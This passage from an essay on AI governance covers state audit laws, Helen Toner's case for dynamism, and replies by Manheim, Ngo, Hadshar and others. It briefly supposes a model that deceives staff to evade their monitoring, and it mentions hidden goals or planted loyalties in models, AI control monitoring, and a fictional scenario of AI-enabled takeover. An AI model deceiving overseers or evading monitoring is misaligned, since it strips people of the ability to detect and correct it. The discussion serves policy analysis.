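Illinois went further in July 2026 by making audits compulsory. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. California's legislators had considered requiring audits in their own law, but delayed the requirement to 2030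 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis. They later dropped it.

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors. One sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. The other creates a register of auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from doing audits that state law requires, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. A register could make audits more trustworthy, but it also makes auditors seek permission for that work, and a rigid entry test could put them in Sassoon's position. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Postrel might see some value in competing regimes, though developers can't choose freely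 among them if they want customers in every state.

The federal government could still undo some of this. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted.

### Toner's later proposals

Toner went beyond the essay in the interview that 80,000 Hours published in November 2025. She asked advocates of concentrating power for guardrails, a way to reverse the concentration, and evidence that it is needed. She also explained how power could concentrate without anyone intending it. If the best AI stays extremely expensive, only rich companies and governments will build it. Strict regulation could have the same effect by keeping newcomers out. Taxes and antitrust law could spread the gains if expense were the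 only problem, but she noted that they would not make AI safer.

She also wanted more people, including workers at AI companies, to understand AI well enough to weigh its benefits and risks. She wanted governments to hire or train technical experts so that a few specialists inside companies don't make all the decisions. She named cyberdefence, biodefence and AI control, which includes using some AI systems to monitor others, as ways to build resilience.

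Toner's most distinctive request is for a science of AI, which she thinks gets far too little investment compared with the engineering that makes models more capable. Researchers can't yet explain well how models generalise from their training data, or why they fail in such odd places, so people mostly have to try a system in a new setting to find out whether it will work there. Better science would also help supply the evidence she demands from anyone who wants to concentrate power.

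Some of this research could reduce both of the dangers she is trying to balance. Wiblin pointed out that a method for finding hidden goals in a model might reveal either a goal that emerged by accident in training or a secret loyalty someone had planted to seize power. Toner agreed, but added that the benefit is more one-sided if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, because people would still have to worry about power grabs but not about AI takeover.

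### What could stop a dangerous system

Where readers would expect solutions, Toner writes "I don't really have them." The state laws show how much the lack of solutions matters. In 2028, a large developer might discover that its new model is deceiving staff to evade their monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, and carry on regardless. It would have to tell New York within 72 hours, but New York's law gives no official the power to order the model switched off. A worried employee in California could go to the attorney general, and an auditor for Illinois might later record that the company had departed from its framework.

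The developer could promise in its framework to halt in such a case. New York could fine it up to $1 million for breaking that promise, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Even the larger fine is only 0.6 per cent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large", and bad publicity would probably worry the company more. The company could also rewrite the promise, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

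A reasonable defence of Toner's approach is that governments need knowledge before they need stronger powers. In 2023 she thought licensing unworkable partly because government lacked expertise, and officials who can't understand an audit are unlikely to know when to stop a training run. On this reading, her measures prepare governments to decide later whether they need stronger powers. But she doesn't say what evidence should trigger those powers or who should hold them, and agreeing on that during an emergency would be very difficult.

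A few items on her list could restrain a system directly. AI control might catch a model misbehaving, but only if its developer chooses to use it well. Precautionary friction delays open releases but doesn't limit what a company does internally. Her own example of muddling through competently involved stronger measures. She told 80,000 Hours that the world arguably muddled through with nuclear weapons, but with a massive international treaty and a huge monitoring apparatus, and nothing on her list for AI is comparable.

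Toner said her best hope was that "we might just get lucky", with AI developing gradually enough for competitors to catch up and without dangers that require central control. Her proposals might well be enough in that case. If a single company instead developed a dangerous system within a few months, officials would hear about it sooner under her proposals but would still need another legal means of stopping it.

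## How safety and governance writers responded

Toner's essay drew few published replies. In mid-2025 it had 57 likes and 20 comments on her newsletter, compared with 78 likes for her April post against nonproliferation and 350 for a June post on unresolved debates about AI. One reader recommended the passage with Postrel's five rules as part of a vision of the future that people building very capable AI should aim for. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded the essay for its podcast of course readings. BlueDot's short description says that Toner wants dynamist solutions to the risks from AI, but omits her admission that she doesn't have them.

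### Manheim on the speed of change

On 19 May 2025, a week after the essay, David Manheim published a detailed reply, "The Fragility of Naive Dynamism", in his newsletter *Exploring Cooperation*. Manheim had already written a paper arguing against Bostrom's urn metaphor. He calls Toner's essay excellent and thinks she picked the right dimension of the dispute, but he worries that dynamism depends on a stable background and that very fast technological change could remove that stability.

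His argument comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do well by cooperating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Repeating the game can change this, because a player who cheats may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. This only works if the players expect to play again and expect the game to stay much the same.

As an invented example, suppose two AI companies agree to test their models for a month before release. Each earns 3 per round while both keep the agreement. A company that cheats earns 5 once, after which the agreement collapses and both earn 1 per round. Let *d* be the chance that the game continues on the same terms for another round, and suppose that neither company earns anything more once it stops. On average, a company earns 3/(1 − *d*) by keeping the agreement and 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) by cheating. These amounts are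 equal when *d* is 50 per cent. At 80 per cent, a company earns 15 by keeping the agreement and 9 by cheating. At 30 per cent, it earns about 4.3 by keeping the agreement and 5.4 by cheating, so both companies cheat even though the payoffs per round haven't changed.

Manheim thinks fast change can create uncertainty, which is worse than a lower *d*. Under uncertainty, the players don't know the payoffs or even which game they are in. He distinguishes this from probability, where they know the odds, as they do with dice. Under uncertainty, the two companies couldn't do this calculation at all. He writes that new weapons have always altered the terms on which states cooperate, but that the changes mostly took decades or centuries, which left time to settle into new arrangements. He takes the broader point from Alvin Toffler, who warned in *Future Shock* (1970) that societies become unstable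 unless they consciously manage the pace and kind of change.

This bears on two of Postrel's rules. Lasting, enforceable commitments are hard to make when nobody knows what a promise will mean in two years. People also need time to develop competing sets of specific rules and find out which work. The Turkish fishers whom Postrel admires took more than a decade to agree on their rota, and they might never have agreed if the fish had moved every few months.

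Manheim wants more housing, energy and transport, and agrees that governments obstruct them too readily. But he thinks it is a mistake to treat this sort of building and the race to advance AI or synthetic biology as the same thing and call both "progress". He argues that more housing changes the world in fairly predictable ways, while a transforming technology changes many things at once, including some that seem unrelated to it. His example is the car, which he credits with helping to cause the sexual revolution because it let young people get away from their neighbours.

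The example rather counts against him, because early in the twentieth century a car would have looked like better transport, which is the sort of progress he wants to speed up. The distinction is easier to apply to AI that is meant to outperform people at nearly everything, since that is clearly more than an improvement in transport. But with most inventions, people may only be able to tell afterwards which kind they are.

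Manheim's replacement for the urn is more useful. Drawing balls from an urn suggests one person making one choice at a time, but he points out that many people pursue technologies at once, in a system too complex for anyone to steer. He imagines civilisation moving through a space of possible technologies. Most inventions barely alter its course. Some bring it to a fork, as machine vision and big data did when they made stable surveillance states possible without making them inevitable. Some parts of the space contain attractors, states that civilisation gets drawn into and, in the worst cases, such as extinction or a perpetual dictatorship, can't leave.

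In this picture, a world government set up to prevent extinction could be a trap, which is close to Toner's complaint about Bostrom. Speed also matters, unlike in the urn model, because a slower civilisation has more time to see where it is heading. But Manheim gives no method for locating the attractors, and someone convinced that superhuman AI lies inside one would want to stop as firmly as someone convinced that it is a black ball.

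Manheim's reply mostly doesn't apply to Toner's own position, and he more or less says so himself: "I don't think we disagree". A naive dynamist would want change to be as fast as possible, whereas Toner supports delaying some open releases. But his argument does apply to the policies she lists. Audits and transparency only help if outsiders have time to read what companies disclose, work out what is wrong and respond, and she doesn't say how fast AI could advance before they no longer have that time. If Manheim is right, a consistent dynamist may have to slow down the most advanced AI to keep the rest of society open to experiment. Toner doesn't draw that conclusion, though her essay is compatible with it.

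Manheim also struggles to offer a remedy. He rejects better planning and better regulatory choke points, and asks for a culture that admires building but expects people to agree together before leaping into the unknown. He thinks the least cautious developers shouldn't be able to pursue the most radical AI on their own. That is reasonable, but if a society decided against building smarter-than-human AI and one company went ahead anyway, someone would have to stop it, and disapproval probably wouldn't be enough. He is also a little inconsistent about compromise. He suggests moving two-thirds of the way from stasis to dynamism and then stopping, but later calls ending up in the middle "at best a mediocre solution".

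Readers said little of substance. On one discussion board, the only comment was a computer-generated summary. A commenter elsewhere raised a problem for dynamists in general. Evolution and capitalism both improve things by trial and error, but what they select for, survival or capital, may have less and less to do with what people want. Toner's condition about human agency partly answers this, because it gives her a reason to object to a process that is very good at selecting for something other than what people want.

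### The odds of losing control

Some people took Toner to mean that there was little to worry about. She told 80,000 Hours that they asked her whether she really thought everyone could build AI and it would be "totally fine". She answered that people should be more worried, because they have two dangers to balance and the usual remedy for one makes the other worse. The misreading is understandable, since many people who want to spread AI as widely as possible do think talk of extinction is silly.

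This balance is so hard to strike because people disagree about the risk. According to Wiblin, well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent, and arguing about it has not brought them together. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent may find concentrated power very sad but accept it as necessary for survival, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent will think that concentrating power creates far more risk than it removes.

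Another example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that putting all advanced AI under one project would halve the risk of losing control, but would add five percentage points to the risk that the people running the project set up a lasting tyranny. Suppose also that the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen.

| Risk of losing control without the project | Risk of losing control with it | Added risk of tyranny | Change in total risk |
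|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5% | Up 4.95 points |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | None |
| 50% | 25% | 5% | Down 20 points |

On these numbers, only people who put the risk of losing control above 10 per cent should support the project. But the threshold depends heavily on the other two assumptions. If the project cut the risk of losing control by only a tenth, even someone who put that risk at 50 per cent would see no net benefit. If good safeguards kept the added risk of tyranny to one percentage point, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent.

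People who will never agree about loss of control can still usefully debate how much safety a single project would provide and how well anyone could restrain it. These questions are close to the ones Toner asks when she demands evidence and guardrails from people who want to concentrate power, and they seem easier to make progress on than the probability of an AI takeover.

Wiblin hoped for policies that would reduce one danger without adding to the other, and thought people had not tried hard enough to find them. He also said that export controls leave other countries exposed to exploitation by the United States if nearly all the computing power for AI is there. Toner said this was "probably directionally right" but that she hadn't thought about it much.

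That is a real gap in her position. In the same interview she defended controls on the machines that make advanced chips, which CSET had studied in 2019, partly because the controls keep China dependent on American chips and give the United States and its allies a strategic advantage. There may be good reasons for the controls, but they are a plan to keep a powerful technology in fewer hands, and she doesn't ask the same questions about them that she asks about other such plans.

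### Safety researchers who worry about power

When Toner described the AI safety community's instinct for concentration, Wiblin objected that it had "shifted quite a bit in the last few years". She agreed, but said that a single, well-managed project was still a strong default. Wiblin traced the instinct to the 2000s, when people in the field expected AI to improve itself very rapidly, perhaps without much computing power. That would concentrate power whether anyone wanted it or not. He thought people believed this much less than before, but that it had shaped how they talked about the problem and its influence was hard to remove.

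Toner had already acknowledged the shift in her essay. She gives some of the credit to Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI whistleblower and the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, who began sharing a draft on the subject with other safety people in mid-2024. She also mentions Jeremy Howard, from outside the safety community, who takes powerful AI seriously but considers centralised power a worse danger than misaligned superintelligence. By her account, safety people had discussed AI-assisted "stable totalitarianism" for some time before many of them treated it as a reason to doubt centralised control.

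The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo had already described a division similar to Toner's in a 2024 talk to effective altruists in Boston. He said some people fear a kind of anarchy in which terrorists or companies gain the power to do enormous damage, and they want central control to prevent it. Others fear that a few people or AI systems will end up in charge, and they want decentralisation. Ngo leaned towards the second group but thought both had a point. He warned that AI safety could defeat its own purposes, as he believes environmentalists did when they blocked nuclear power. For example, he said, centralising power over AI might create the conditions for an AI takeover.

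Ngo associated the wish for control with Democrats and East Coast elites, and the wish for openness with Republicans and the West Coast. Postrel meant her contrast to cut across party lines, and a commenter gave a good reason to think Ngo's does too: the American left's campaigns against monopolies and social media companies are also about a few firms holding unaccountable power.

Ngo proposed bridging the divide by treating AI governance as something like writing a constitution, with checks and balances that both sides could trust. An agency that simply approves or vetoes AI systems would not satisfy him. He offered no design, but he did name a standard that a licensing regime would have to meet.

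Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, has worked out the danger of concentrated power in more detail. She first set out the case in *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar 2025) in April, a month before Toner's essay, so it did not begin as a reply. Toner's essay mostly concerns people who would concentrate power on purpose to make AI safe, but Hadshar thinks power could become concentrated without them. Running a huge company or staging a coup now takes the cooperation of thousands of people, who can refuse. With enough capable AI, a small group could do either without their help. Governments that got most of their revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to look after their citizens.

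Hadshar's illustrative scenario, published in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, begins in 2029, when a fictional company called Apex AI automates AI research. The American government fears China, so it brings all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035 executives from Apex and another company could seize control outright, but they don't need to, because their systems already shape every major decision. Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised, but it gives a concrete answer to Toner's question about what happens after a single project wins, and it shows how public officials could lose control of a project even with seats on its board.

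In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar was sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI and preferred a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites together. Under this model, an international body would contract with several competing developers. This would combine oversight with competition, which is the sort of middle ground Toner says she is looking for. But it might not stop the developers from racing each other, which was the reason for wanting fewer of them.

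The view that Toner criticised has lost support in the field, but people who worry about concentrated power still feel they have to answer it. 80,000 Hours now lists extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but it ranks takeover by AI systems first. It knows of only a few dozen people working to prevent AI from concentrating power, and fewer who do so full-time. The first of the main arguments it lists against that work is that concentrated power could reduce other risks from AI.

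### Resilience without the fear of takeover

Some writers reach conclusions much like Toner's but are less worried about superintelligence. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread through society slowly and remain under human control. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Toner praised them and agreed that an AI system's capabilities don't by themselves give it power, because people decide what to let it do. She was less confident that people would keep deploying AI cautiously, and noted that the pair had left out military AI. She said she didn't yet know whether AI would remain a tool.

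Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson and don't mention Toner, but they object to nonproliferation for much the same reasons as she does. They add that a single breakthrough in making training cheaper could undermine the approach. Their alternative, a modest delay and heavy investment in resilience, is also much like hers.

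Kapoor and Narayanan also offer a test that is more precise than calling a policy stasist. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure, and the more of these it does, the stronger the justification it needs. A licensing regime imposed by executive order would do all three. If Congress passed the same regime after a full debate, it would do only the first two, though Postrel would object to the licensing board either way. Kapoor and Narayanan's test seems better on this point, because a public that has agreed to a restriction can also vote to remove it.

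Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence from earlier scares about technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would at first have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online, though Congress eventually passed something much narrower. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was hard on defenders, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Societies recovered from those attacks, which is encouraging about hacking but less so about an engineered pandemic. Their essay also deals with the misuse of AI, not with systems that escape human control, so it has little to offer someone who puts the risk of such an escape at 50 per cent.

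Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the appeal of central control to how government works, whereas Toner attributes it to habits of thought in AI safety. They point out that resilience requires legislators to find money and many agencies to cooperate, which the American federal government is bad at, while a president can restrict a few companies with an order. If they are right, politicians unfamiliar with Bostrom's urn argument will be drawn to the same controls, so changing minds in the AI safety community won't be enough to prevent this.
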